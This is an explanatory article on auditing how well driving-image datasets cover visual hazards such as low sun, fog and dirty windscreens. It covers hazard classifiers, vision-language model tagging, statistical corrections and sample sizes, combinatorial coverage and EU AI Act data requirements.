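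The vague tags may help explain a result from Becker and colleagues, who compared how a vehicle detector behaved in different weather. Rainy and snowy daytime images differed from clear ones by little more than random variation, while night images differed clearly. Concluding that rain is harmless would be risky, because the tag doesn't distinguish drizzle from a downpour and averaging could obscure the images in which rain affects the detector.

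In nuScenes, another driving dataset, the information comes as a short description of each scene. *nuScenes* (2019) lists 1,000 scenes with a total of 5.5 hours and 40,000 labelled frames, so one description covers about 20 seconds of driving and 40 labelled frames, and "rain" may not be true of all of them. *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather* (2020) considered these weather labels noisy and kept only frames for which they agreed with historical weather records. Even then, the rain images showed drops on the lens but no visible falling rain. Identifying which hazard the rain produced therefore requires looking at the image, even when a weather record confirms that it was raining.

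Time-of-day labels are much more reliable. For *CROWD* (2026), a dataset of dashcam videos, a reviewer relabelled 225 randomly chosen segments as day or night without seeing the existing labels. All 225 matched, which suggests an error rate of at most 1.7%. Auditors can test other tags in the same way before relying on them.

Tags can also narrow a search. BDD100K has no tag for a low sun, but 2,004 training images and 307 validation images are tagged as clear weather at dawn or dusk. Many of these will have the sun behind the car or below the horizon, but looking through 2,311 images is much quicker than looking through all 79,863. Only 143 images across both sets are tagged as foggy, so an auditor can check every one by hand. That would find images wrongly tagged as foggy, but it would miss foggy images that have another weather tag or none.

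## Detecting hazards automatically

Searching by hand becomes impractical long before a dataset reaches the size of a car maker's video archive. For *SearchAD* (Embacher, Uhrig and colleagues, 2026), annotators searched 423,798 images from eleven driving datasets, including Cityscapes and BDD100K, for 90 rare kinds of object and scene. This took a specialised company eight months, at more than a minute per image. At one minute each, a million frames would take one person about 16,700 hours, or roughly ten years of full-time work. A camera recording 30 frames a second produces a million frames in just over nine hours. Even if the auditor keeps only one frame per second, ten cars can record a million frames in a week.

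Software can do the first pass, but the auditor has to know how often it is wrong.

### The WildDash 2 classifiers

*Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, the 2022 paper that presents WildDash 2, describes an early, well-documented attempt by Zendel, Schörghuber and colleagues in the AIT group. They trained a separate image classifier for each of the ten hazard clusters. Each classifier takes a whole frame as input and outputs "none", "low" or "high", the severity grades that people had already given to the dataset's 5,032 frames.

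The researchers started with ResNet50, a standard 50-layer network already trained to recognise everyday objects, and trained it further on the hazard grades. They shrank the frames to 768 by 432 pixels so that the classifiers could process large amounts of video quickly. They used a random 80% of the frames for training and the other 20% for validation. Because most frames lack most hazards, a network can learn to predict "none" almost every time. To counter this, they used focal loss, a training penalty that gives less weight to frames the network already classifies with confidence.

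The paper reports accuracy and macro F1 for each classifier. The F1 score for a grade combines precision, the share of frames given that grade that truly have it, with recall, the share of frames truly of that grade that the classifier labels correctly. Macro F1 is the plain average over the three grades, so a rare grade counts as much as a common one. The other columns in the table follow from the published confusion matrices, which list how many frames of each true grade the classifier gave each grade. "Flagged" means the classifier graded the frame "low" or "high".

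| Cluster | Accuracy | Accuracy of always giving the commonest grade | Macro F1 | Frames with the hazard flagged | Frames without it flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 53.0% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 68.5% | 43.2% |
| Coverage | 79.5% | 73.8% | 61.2% | 64.0% | 7.3% |
| Distortion | 73.5% | 89.5% | 39.1% | 61.3% | 24.5% |
| Hood | 93.1% | 61.7% | 90.4% | 93.0% | 2.9% |
| Occlusion | 57.2% | 44.1% | 57.2% | 86.7% | 36.8% |
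| Overexposure | 91.4% | 85.5% | 69.2% | 67.5% | 1.3% |
| Particles | 80.0% | 92.7% | 48.0% | 85.7% | 18.4% |
| Windscreen | 75.1% | 63.3% | 65.5% | 85.9% | 25.3% |
| Underexposure | 78.5% | 85.9% | 57.7% | 96.0% | 18.7% |
| Variations | 94.4% | 94.0% | 39.1% | 12.5% | 0.2% |

(Most of the matrices contain 1,061 frames, although a fifth of 5,032 is about 1,006. The paper gives no reason for the difference.)

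The classifier for variations, meaning unusual vehicles or clothing, has the highest accuracy but is close to useless. Of its 1,061 validation frames, 997 contain no such variation, so a program that always output "none" would score 94.0%. The trained classifier scores 94.4%. It flags only eight of the 64 frames that contain a variation, and it misgrades all four high-severity frames, three as "none" and one as "low".

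Accuracy can also make a useful classifier look bad. The underexposure classifier is less accurate than always answering "none", because it flags many frames that people considered bright enough. But it misses only six of the 149 dark frames, so it is a good filter if someone checks the results. The overexposure classifier rarely gives false alarms, but it labels 27 of the 90 high-severity frames "none". An auditor using it to look for a low sun would miss nearly a third of the worst overexposed frames.

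Zendel and colleagues report that the classifiers cut the effort of finding interesting frames by a factor of about ten for six clusters: coverage, hood, occlusion, overexposure, windscreen and underexposure. They don't show how they calculated this factor, and it can't hold for every cluster on the validation frames. People graded occlusion "high" in 44% of those frames, so even a perfect filter would let an annotator skip little more than half of them. A tenfold saving is more plausible for raw dashcam video, where difficult frames are rarer, and Zendel's thesis presents the classifiers as prototypes for that use. The researchers consider 5,000 frames too few to train classifiers that work reliably on arbitrary driving images.

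### Correcting the count

The following results for the particles classifier, with "low" and "high" combined, show what happens when an audit accepts machine-generated tags without checking them.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, rain or snow in the air | 66 | 11 | 77 |
| None | 181 | 803 | 984 |
| Total | 247 | 814 | 1,061 |

Particles are present in 77 frames (7.3%), but the classifier flags 247 (23.3%). An auditor who counted flags would report about three times the true number, and only about one flagged frame in four would show particles. The effect on hazard coverage is worse because coverage needs only one image per entry. In a dataset of 1,000 clear images, the classifier would raise about 184 false alarms, and the audit would record particles as covered.

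A formula can correct the percentage, though not the coverage score. It needs the classifier's sensitivity (Se), the share of frames with the hazard that it flags, and its specificity (Sp), the share of frames without the hazard that it leaves unflagged. Here Se is 66/77, or 0.857, and Sp is 803/984, or 0.816. If π is the true share of frames with the hazard, the flagged share p consists of correct flags and false alarms:

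p = Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)

Collecting the terms with π gives p = (Se + Sp − 1) × π + (1 − Sp), and solving for π gives

π = (p + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, a 1978 method from epidemiology, where screening tests also produce false positives. Researchers now use it for language models that grade answers, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it the same way. For the particles classifier, it gives (0.233 + 0.816 − 1) / (0.857 + 0.816 − 1), or 0.073, which matches the true 7.3%. This doesn't show that the method works elsewhere, because Se and Sp come from the same frames.

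### When the correction fails

The estimate is unreliable when the hazard is rare. If 1% of the frames in a new dataset show particles, the classifier will flag about 19.1% of them. If none do, it will flag 18.4%. The classifier's specificity was measured on 984 frames and is uncertain by about ±2.4 percentage points. That alone makes the corrected estimate uncertain by about 3.6 points, so the auditor can't distinguish 1% from zero. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), which studies a similar problem in content moderation, also finds that the false positive rate dominates the error for rare categories.

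A new dataset can also change the classifier's error rates. Suppose its cameras are older and their hazy pictures lower the specificity from 0.816 to 0.75. With particles in 1% of frames, the classifier flags 25.6%, and the formula with the old error rates gives an estimate of 10.7%. If the new images are easier and the specificity rises to 0.90, the classifier flags 10.8% and the formula gives minus 11%. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets negative estimates to zero. An auditor should also report the negative number, because it may be the only sign that the old error rates no longer apply.

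Sensitivity depends on how strong the hazard is. The particles classifier flagged 22 of the 23 high-severity frames but only 44 of the 54 low-severity ones, so it would miss a larger share of hazard frames in a dataset with mostly thin mist.

The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, measures how much better the classifier is than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction becomes unstable as this value shrinks, and that any error from borrowed values of Se and Sp grows in proportion. In one of Fiedler's tests, the same language model graded biology answers from two other models, and the value was 0.38 for one and 0.09 for the other. The hazard classifier's value is 0.67 for particles, 0.25 for blur and 0.12 for variations, so correcting the results for blur and variations would be unwise even on similar images.

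No formula can help if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a case in which software that checks chatbot conversations reported no defects, which gave no information about how many there were.

### Tagging with vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words, so an auditor can ask about a new checklist entry without first collecting training images for it. Developers already use such models to tag driving data. *M4World* (2026) uses one to describe the weather and time of day from the first frame of each video clip. Using only the first frame saves computation, but if the car turns into a low sun three seconds later, the tag won't show it.

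Error rates vary greatly between conditions. *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (Yoo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models on 800 frames from Seeing Through Fog, a northern European dataset that already has weather labels. The sample had 100 frames for each combination of weather and time of day. The table shows how often Qwen3-VL-8B, the best-documented of the three models, named the right weather.

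| Condition | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 89% | 90% |
| Dense fog | 96% | 65% |
| Light fog | 56% | 9% |
| Clear | 75% | 21% |

The answer "fog" counted as correct for both light and dense fog, so the 9% means that the model mostly failed to detect any fog. The other two models scored 4% and 5%. A search for fog with these models would return mainly dense fog in daylight, and an auditor might conclude that a dataset with plenty of light fog at night has none.

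The model also reported snow in 53 of the 200 clear frames, and in 47 of those it described the road as covered in snow. It probably treated snow on the ground as snowy weather, an ambiguity that also affects BDD100K's tags. Separate questions about snow in the air and snow on the road would avoid some of these errors. Models can also miss rain. In *Multi-Agent Visual-Language Reasoning for Comprehensive Highway Scene Understanding* (2025), a model recognised every snowy highway scene and over 90% of the clear ones, but mistook some rainy scenes for clear when the signs of rain were faint.

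The most relevant result for detecting a low sun comes from Rivera and colleagues, who had several models tag 257 hand-labelled German street scenes. For brightness that impairs vision, the best model reached 88.7% accuracy and a macro F1 of 81.6%. For weather, the best model reached 76.7% accuracy but a macro F1 of only 37.5%, so it must have done badly on the rarer conditions. Glare may be easier because it is a yes-or-no question about something plainly visible. But most of the other models did much worse on glare, so a good result with one model doesn't mean another will do well.

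The same researchers compared vision-language models with ResNets trained on BDD100K's own weather tags. The ResNets had slightly higher accuracy (77.1% against 75.1%), while the best vision-language model had a higher F1 score (71.8% against 66.0%). A small trained classifier is therefore competitive for a standard condition with thousands of labelled examples. It may also be much faster. The vision-language model that was best at detecting glare needed 4.8 seconds per image on one high-end graphics processor, or 55 days for a million images, and each further question adds more time.

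Ünal, Dierend and colleagues (2026), in *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain*, tested four models on a much longer list, which resembles a hazard checklist. Its 232 entries describe conditions that can affect where an automated car may drive, including 12 kinds of weather and 42 "trigger conditions", such as signs that are hard to read. The researchers collected ten images per entry. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick recognised 69% to 77% of the weather images and 65% to 72% of the trigger conditions. Molmo-72B recognised 32% and 26%, respectively.

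These figures are probably optimistic for ordinary footage, because the researchers chose images that show each condition unmistakably, mostly in daylight. Each image is also labelled with only one condition, even if it shows several, so the test can measure how much a model misses but not how many false alarms it raises. Auditors therefore can't use it to calculate specificity. Ünal and colleagues conclude that the models are not reliable enough to monitor a car's surroundings on their own, but are useful for checking recorded data under human supervision.

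GPT-4o's results depended heavily on the prompt. It recognised 40% of the images when it received all 232 names in a single list, and 59% when five separate prompts each covered one group, such as weather or road markings. Adding definitions and step-by-step instructions raised this to 73%. Asking the model to check its answers to the single-list prompt lowered the result from 40% to 36%. The best method sends each image five times and uses about 24,500 tokens (pieces of words) of instructions in total, compared with about 1,400 for the single list. A million frames would therefore need over 24 billion tokens of text alone.

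*AnchorReasoning* (2026) uses a similar prompt with a written definition for each weather type. The model can leave the answer empty, and is also told to give a confidence value and a short description of the visual evidence. The description helps whoever checks the tag later, since "white streaks in front of the headlights" is quicker to confirm than "snowy". But the prompt, like BDD100K's tags, allows only one weather type per image. One yes-or-no question per checklist entry would suit an audit better.

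Several of the models in these studies were old by late 2026, and the others were small. Newer models may well do better, especially at night, but the auditor still has to measure their errors on the dataset being audited.

### Searching with image embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the content of an image or a text. Models trained on pairs of images and captions produce similar embeddings for a photo of a foggy street and the words "a foggy street", so software can rank the images in a dataset by similarity to a written query. The software computes the image embeddings only once, so searching for each new checklist entry takes little computation.

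Embacher and colleagues used their hand-labelled images to test this. Their measure, average precision, is higher when a search ranks relevant images near the top. If a dataset has two images of fog and the search ranks them 5th and 20th, the precision is 1/5 at the first and 2/20 at the second, so the average precision is 15%. The best method, NARADIO, averaged 14.3% over all 90 classes. For scene classes, which include fog, snow and tunnels, another method reached 26.0% and NARADIO only 15.4%. Written queries generally worked better than example images, which helps because the checklist already supplies the words.

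Scores this low rule out automatic labelling, but they are less of a problem for checking coverage. In the invented fog example, the auditor would have a usable image after looking at five, if the ground truth is good. Accepting the top results without looking at them is risky. In one documented error, the search returned a dirty windscreen as fog, and accepting that image would fill a gap in the particles cluster with an image from the windscreen cluster.

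### Detectors for dirty lenses

Specialised detectors can do better on a single hazard. Beránek and colleagues trained nine segmentation networks on WoodScape's images of dirty lenses to assign each pixel to one of four classes, from clear to opaque. The best network labelled 94.0% of the pixels correctly. An older system that grades tiles of four by four pixels reached 87.4%, although its developers used the full collection of 76,448 images, most of which are not public. Only about 39% of the pixels in the public images are clear, so labelling every pixel "clear" would score badly, unlike on the WildDash variations.

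WoodScape's images come in runs of seven or eight consecutive frames, and the original split put frames from the same run into both the training and the test set. A network could therefore score well by recognising scenes from training. Beránek and colleagues made a new split that keeps each run together, but its 497 test images show only about 65 different scenes. Pixel accuracy also doesn't measure how many images contain a small but badly placed patch of mud that the detector misses altogether.

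### A procedure for large datasets

A sensible approach is to have software search for possible hazards and people check the frames it flags. The auditor first thins out the video, for example to one frame per scene, so that near-duplicates don't inflate the counts. The software then scores every remaining frame for each checklist entry. The threshold for flagging should be low, because a person can reject a false alarm in seconds but will never see a frame that the software didn't flag.

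People then check the flagged frames, starting with the highest scores. To confirm coverage, they can stop once they find a usable image. To estimate how common the hazard is, they need to check all the flagged frames or a random sample.

Annotators should also check a random sample of the unflagged frames. These should be mixed in with the flagged frames and not identified, because annotators who know that a frame was unflagged will expect to find nothing in it. Suppose an auditor searches 100,000 frames for a low sun. The software flags 2,000, and annotators confirm 600 of them. The auditor draws 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged frames at random, and annotators find a low sun in three. That rate of 0.3% suggests that the software missed about 294 frames. The dataset would therefore contain about 894 frames with a low sun, of which the software found about two thirds.

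With only three finds, this estimate is rough. The 95% confidence interval for the share runs from about 0.06% to 0.87%, or from 60 to 860 missed frames. The software may have found from 41% to 91% of the frames with a low sun. If the auditor keeps several frames per scene, the interval should be wider. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar dependence by repeatedly drawing whole groups of related items at random and recalculating the result each time, and an auditor can do the same with scenes.

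This estimate is safer than the Rogan–Gladen correction because it doesn't rely on error rates from another dataset. The correction can still save work if new recordings keep coming from the same cameras and routes, as long as the auditor regularly rechecks Se and Sp on a fresh random sample. For a rare hazard, most frames in that sample should be free of it, because specificity matters most. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes a way to choose this balance to make the confidence interval as short as possible.

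Proving that a hazard is missing takes far more checking than finding it. If a random sample of n frames contains no example, the true share could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. If people check 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged frames and find no low sun, up to about 294 of the 98,000 could still show one. Lowering that limit to ten would require checking about 29,400 frames. An auditor who stops at 1,000 should report "none found, at most about 300 likely" instead of "missing".

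A targeted sample can narrow the estimate with less work. The auditor can sample more heavily from frames that scored just below the threshold or are tagged as dawn or dusk, then weight the results so that the estimate still holds for the whole dataset. For low sun, an even better method is to calculate the sun's position in each frame, if the dataset records time, position and direction of travel. The auditor then needs to check only the frames where the sun was low and ahead of the car. Clouds or buildings will have hidden it in many of these, but if no frame meets the condition, the dataset certainly lacks this hazard, and nobody has to open an image to confirm it.

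## Scoring coverage and deciding how much is enough

With the search finished, the auditor can calculate the basic coverage score:

coverage = entries found / relevant entries

For example, the experts in the first stereo audit searched two Middlebury datasets and KITTI for the 289 entries they had judged relevant. The audit appears in the 2017 journal paper reprinted in Zendel's thesis, and the percentages in the table are calculated here from that paper's counts.

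| Dataset | Image pairs | Pairs with a marked hazard | Entries found | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006 | 26 | 19 | 34 | 11.8% |
| Middlebury 2014 | 23 | 17 | 57 | 19.7% |
| KITTI | 194 | 62 | 76 | 26.3% |

KITTI has the highest score, as expected of the largest dataset and the only one recorded on roads. It covers a third more entries than Middlebury 2014 but has more than eight times as many image pairs. Middlebury 2014 also covers far more entries than its predecessor with three fewer pairs, so dataset size is a poor guide to coverage. Some of KITTI's lead comes from recording flaws, such as motion blur and reflections on the windscreen. Someone cleaning up the dataset might have deleted those images, which would have lowered its coverage.

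All three datasets lack many of the hazards caused by interacting light sources, the air, or the sensor. Most of the hazards the experts found involve overexposure, underexposure, occlusion or surfaces with little texture. The 26.3% of the checklist that KITTI covers is therefore not an even sample, so an auditor should publish the list of gaps along with the score.

The three scores can't be added, because the datasets share some hazards. If every hazard in the Middlebury datasets also occurs in KITTI, the combined coverage is still 26.3%. If the datasets had no hazards in common, it would be 167 of 289 entries, or 57.8%. To get the real figure, the auditor has to compare the lists of covered hazards entry by entry.

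### Undecided entries

KITTI's score of 26.3% excludes the 106 entries that the experts left undecided, although some of them probably apply to stereo vision. If all 106 apply and KITTI contains none of them, its coverage is 76 / (289 + 106), or 19.2%. If all 106 apply and KITTI contains every one, its coverage is (76 + 106) / (289 + 106), or 46.1%. Entries that don't apply drop out of the calculation, so the actual coverage lies between these limits.

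The same calculation gives 8.6% to 35.4% for Middlebury 2006 and 14.4% to 41.3% for Middlebury 2014. KITTI's range is about 27 percentage points wide, while the basic scores of the best and worst datasets are less than 15 points apart. Even the ranking is uncertain, because Middlebury 2014 would overtake KITTI if it contained at least 20 more of the undecided hazards. That seems unlikely for a small dataset recorded under controlled conditions, but the counts don't rule it out.

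An auditor can report the range next to the basic score and then try to narrow it. Camera settings, recording logs or a conversation with the people who made the dataset may settle many of the undecided entries.

There is no generally accepted threshold for good coverage. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024), which deals with driving scenarios rather than image hazards, concludes that 100% is not always practical or necessary and leaves suitable thresholds to future research. For visual hazards, even 100% could be too little, because the basic score counts a hazard as covered after a single image.

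### How many images each hazard needs

If a street model correctly labels the only low-sun image in a test set, it might handle low sun well, or it might fail on half of all such images and have labelled this one correctly by chance. Testing more images reduces the role of chance, and a short calculation shows by how much.

The auditor first has to define a failure, for example that the model misses a pedestrian. Let p be the share of all low-sun images on which it fails. The chance that it passes one randomly chosen image is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent images is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. If p is large, a long run without a failure is unlikely. The upper limit for p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which such a run would happen only once in 20 attempts:

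(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the limit is roughly 3/n, the same as for the random check of unflagged frames.

| Images passed without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 96 | 3% |
| 299 | 1% |

A model that passes all 12 of its low-sun test images could still fail on more than 20% of low-sun images in general. If it passes all 96 of 96, the upper limit on its failure rate drops to about 3%. The basic coverage score is the same for both test sizes. With one failure in the test, the limits rise to about 34% for 12 images and 4.8% for 96.

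A developer can also use the table in reverse to set a target number of images for each hazard. Accepting a failure rate of 5% requires 59 images without a failure, and accepting 1% requires 299. Somebody still has to decide which rate is acceptable, but that is easier to discuss than whether 40% coverage is better than 30%.

The calculation assumes that the images are independent, but frames from one video are not. A common approximation divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of frames per scene and ρ measures how alike the results within a scene are, from 0 to 1. If the 96 images come from 12 scenes with eight frames each, and ρ is 0.8, they count as about 15 independent images. The limit is about 19%, only slightly better than with one image from each scene.

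The limit also applies only to images like the ones tested. The annotation rules from the second stereo audit favour the image with the strongest effect, and a model that passes many such images will probably do at least as well in milder cases. But a set of only strong cases doesn't show where a model starts to fail. The journal paper therefore recommends test data in which each hazard gradually gets stronger. This takes more images, because splitting 96 images into three strengths leaves 32 for each, which raises the limit for each strength to about 9%.

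If an auditor sets a separate 95% limit for each of ten hazard clusters, the chance that all ten limits hold can be as low as about 60%. Raising the confidence for each cluster to 99.5% solves this but makes the limit about 5.3/n, so 96 images support a claim of 5.4% instead of 3%.

At 96 images per entry, the 289 stereo entries would need 27,744 image pairs, over a hundred times as many as the three datasets have together. Ten clusters would need 960 images, or fewer if some images count towards several clusters. A reasonable compromise for most projects is to require at least one image for every detailed entry and enough images in every cluster to give a useful limit.

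### Combinations of hazards

A model may work with a low sun alone or a smeared windscreen alone but fail when the sun lights up the smears. Coverage of individual hazards doesn't show whether a dataset contains that combination.

Ten clusters, each graded none, low or high, can be combined in 3^10, or 59,049, ways. Testing every combination with 96 images each would take about 5.7 million images. Looking at only two clusters at a time makes the task manageable. Ten clusters form 45 pairs, and each pair has nine possible settings, such as "overexposure high, windscreen low", which gives 405 settings in total.

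Software testers call this pairwise testing, and the general form with t factors at a time is t-way testing. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines the score as

t-way coverage = t-way combinations in the dataset / all valid t-way combinations

So few images can be enough because each one covers several pairwise settings at once. Suppose there are three hazards, a low sun, a dirty windscreen and rain, each either present or absent. They have eight possible combinations and 12 pairwise settings. Each image covers three settings, and four images can cover all 12: one with no hazard, one with sun and dirt, one with sun and rain, and one with dirt and rain. For the ten clusters, each image covers 45 of the 405 settings, so full pairwise coverage needs at least nine images, and about 15 well-chosen ones are enough.

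None of those four images shows all three hazards or a low sun alone. If the model fails on the image with sun and dirt, the auditor can't tell whether the sun alone would have caused the failure. A pairwise set should therefore supplement the images of single hazards.

A high pairwise score can also be misleading, because 225 of the 405 settings have "none" for at least one of the two clusters. A dataset of 20 images, each with a single hazard at one strength, covers all 225 and scores 56% without containing a single combination of hazards. Reporting coverage of the other 180 settings separately would be better.

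### What combinatorial audits have found

In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets* (2020), Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues at Bosch applied the method to images for automated driving. They described a scene in which a child crosses the road in front of a car, using ten factors, including time of day, fog, rain, reflections on the road and the pedestrian's contrast with the background. After removing combinations they considered impossible, they had 9,216 complete ones. They then used an open-source program called PICT to select the tests.

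| Factors combined at a time | Combinations to cover | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 321 | 21 |
| 3 | 2,217 | 73 |
| 4 | 9,866 | 210 |
| 5 | 29,600 | 544 |

The team already had eight test scenes, which covered 175 of the 321 pairs (54.5%). PICT needed another 15 to cover the rest. Random sets of 21 tests missed about 28 pairs on average, and sets of 50 still missed about three. Even sets of 100 sometimes missed one or two.

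Real driving is likely to give worse coverage than this random draw, in which rain and dry weather are equally common. In the WildDash 2 validation frames, people graded particles "high" in 23 of 1,061 frames and variations "high" in four. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about one frame in 12,000. A dataset of 5,000 frames would probably contain no such frame, and collecting another 5,000 in the same way would probably not add one.

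Gladisch and colleagues also scored two public datasets. Without detailed tags for weather or lighting, they instead recorded whether each labelled class was present in an image. For the 34 Cityscapes classes, this gives 2,244 pairwise settings, such as "bus present, tunnel absent". The training images covered 89.8% of them and the validation images 82.9%. In a larger dataset from Audi, with 10,557 images and 38 classes, coverage was 96.4%.

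These scores don't measure coverage of glare or fog, and even as scores for classes they need interpretation. Three labels never change in the Cityscapes training images. For example, part of the recording car is in every image, so every setting without it is missing. These labels account for about 195 of the roughly 229 missing settings, or 85%, and few of those 195 would be worth recording. It is more useful to know that the validation images contain no tunnels, since a developer can't use them to check how a model handles tunnels. In the Audi dataset, a class called "rain dirt" was among those with the most missing combinations, which is the closest either analysis comes to a visual hazard.

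The method also shows how many new tests a late addition to the checklist requires. The researchers added road surface friction, with four levels, to a road model that already had 15 factors and 420 pairwise tests. All the existing tests had normal friction, so the other three levels required 63 new ones. When the researchers instead assigned friction levels to the existing tests at random, they usually needed no new ones. For street images, this is a good reason to vary lighting and weather even before anyone has decided to test them.

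Pairwise testing became popular because studies of conventional software, including medical and spacecraft programs, traced many errors to one factor or a combination of two. Neural networks may behave differently. Slight fog, slight blur and slight underexposure each reduce contrast, and a network might cope with any two of them but fail on all three. *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics* (2023) uses combinatorial coverage to anticipate a classifier's errors, but acknowledges that researchers have criticised using such coverage for deep learning. Pairwise testing also needs a limited number of values for each factor, so an auditor has to divide the height of the sun, for example, into bands. Wider bands make full coverage easier to reach.

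Instead of comparing the dataset with every possible combination, an auditor can compare it with combinations that actually occur. *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* defines a second score for this, called set difference combinatorial coverage:

difference = combinations in dataset T that are missing from dataset S / combinations in dataset T

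If tagged recordings from a winter of driving contain 240 of the 405 pairwise settings and the test set lacks 60 of those 240, the difference is 25%. The test set might cover only half of all 405 settings, but the 60 missing settings that appear in the winter recordings are the ones to add first.

Later work mostly generates the missing combinations. Kacker, Kuhn and colleagues (2021) test driving networks by applying combinations of basic image transformations to an existing picture. Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) criticise existing test software because it can't systematically explore such combinations. *Generating Diverse and Rare Inputs for Neural Networks*, by Dola, McDaniel and colleagues, combines settings inside an image-generating model, and Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues propose synthetic images for coverage gaps in driving data. Changing an image's brightness or blur takes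 little effort, and the old ground truth stays valid because nothing in the scene has moved. But a model that passes with artificial smears may still fail with real ones, so such images are better for finding failures than for claiming that a coverage gap has been filled.

### Weighting the entries

The basic score gives every entry the same weight, so an unusual lens fault counts as much as a low sun. An auditor can instead give each entry a weight:

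weighted coverage = total weight of the entries found / total weight of all relevant entries

The choice of weights can change the result completely, as this invented example with four hazards shows. The consequence column rates how dangerous an error would be, from 1 to 10.

| Hazard | Hours per 1,000 hours of driving | Consequence | In the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smudges on the windscreen | 100 | 2 | Yes |
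| Raindrops on the windscreen | 76 | 3 | Yes |
| Low sun in front | 20 | 7 | No |
| Dense fog | 4 | 8 | No |

Unweighted coverage is 50%. Weighting by frequency raises it to 88%, because the dataset includes the two common hazards. Weighting by consequence lowers it to 25%. Weighting by frequency times consequence, as in many risk assessments, gives 71%.

Weighting hazards by frequency is right for estimating a system's average performance. Ordinary test sets do this by default because, as Zendel notes, common aspects of the data have more influence on the results. But rare hazards then have little effect on the score. A developer who looked only at the 88% score could leave fog out permanently, since adding it would raise the score by just two points.

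The frequencies also have to come from the place where the vehicle will drive. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* distinguishes the operational design domain, the conditions for which a system is designed, from the conditions in which it actually operates, and leaves measuring the overlap to future research. Historical weather data can help estimate these frequencies. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), on planning datasets for city driving, considers the weather service Open-Meteo as a source, but cautions that its records come from weather models and may not match the conditions at the vehicle. The records would be good enough to compare a foggy region with a dry one, but they contain no data on dirty windscreens.

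Weighting by consequence keeps the rare but dangerous hazards visible. The ratings are opinions, though, and they depend on the vehicle. Fog is far less dangerous for a delivery robot at walking pace than for a car on a motorway, so the same images would get a different score. A single number also gives no indication of whether the experts agreed. If they rated fog anywhere from 4 to 10, the auditor should calculate the score with both values. (Here it would be 31% or 23%.)

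Severity differs from the other two because it describes an image instead of a hazard. An auditor could give a cluster one point if the dataset has a high-severity image of it and half a point if it has only low-severity ones. A dataset with low-severity images of all ten clusters would then score 50%, and so would one with high-severity images of only five. The first dataset can't test a model on dense fog, and the second may have no fog at all. A cluster with a high-severity image would also get full marks even if it had no low-severity ones, which are often more common on the road. Scoring low and high severity as separate cells, 20 in total, avoids both problems.

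Frequency is more useful for deciding where to add images. In the example, a low sun is present for 2% of the driving time. After 12 images without a failure, the 22% limit on the failure rate means that low-sun failures could affect up to 0.44% of all driving images. With 96 images, this falls to 0.06%. The same 84 extra images would make much less difference for fog, which is present for only 0.4% of the time. A developer might still want them because failures in fog could have serious consequences, and can require a minimum number of images for every hazard with a high consequence rating. With a weighted average alone, thousands of images of smudged windscreens could make up for missing images of fog, which a minimum for each hazard prevents.

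### What standards and law require

The two main references for vehicle developers are ISO 21448, the source of the term "triggering condition", and ISO/PAS 8800, a newer document on the safety of AI in road vehicles. Neither appears to set a general coverage percentage or a minimum number of images per hazard, so developers probably have to choose and justify their own targets. Anyone who relies on either document in a safety argument should check the exact wording in the current edition, which ISO sells.

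*Article 10* of the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, sets the data rules for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's version consolidated as of 27 July 2026, developers have to identify relevant data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address them. Their training, validation and test datasets have to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, to the best extent possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The datasets also have to take account, as far as that purpose requires, of the particular geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which the system will work.

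Article 10 sets no minimum coverage and doesn't mention visual hazards. A hazard coverage audit would still be a sensible way to document gaps, since its checklist starts from the system's task and surroundings. The article allows a combination of datasets to meet the requirements, so a developer could fill a gap in one with images from another. The list of found entries would have to show that the second dataset contains what the first one lacks.

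Article 10 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, leaves only a few of the Act's articles in force for high-risk systems in products covered by Section B of *Annex I*. That section lists vehicle legislation, including the rules for two- and three-wheeled vehicles. The amendment also moved machinery into Section B, which affects cameras used as safety components in industrial machines.

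The data requirements can still reach cars indirectly. According to the European Commission's *Article 109*, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain detailed vehicle rules for AI safety components. This provision has applied since 27 July 2026. It doesn't by itself require car makers to carry out an audit, and it leaves open how much of Article 10 the vehicle rules will include.

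Where Article 10 applies directly, it takes effect later than originally planned. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as identifying people remotely by their faces, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in products such as medical devices. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

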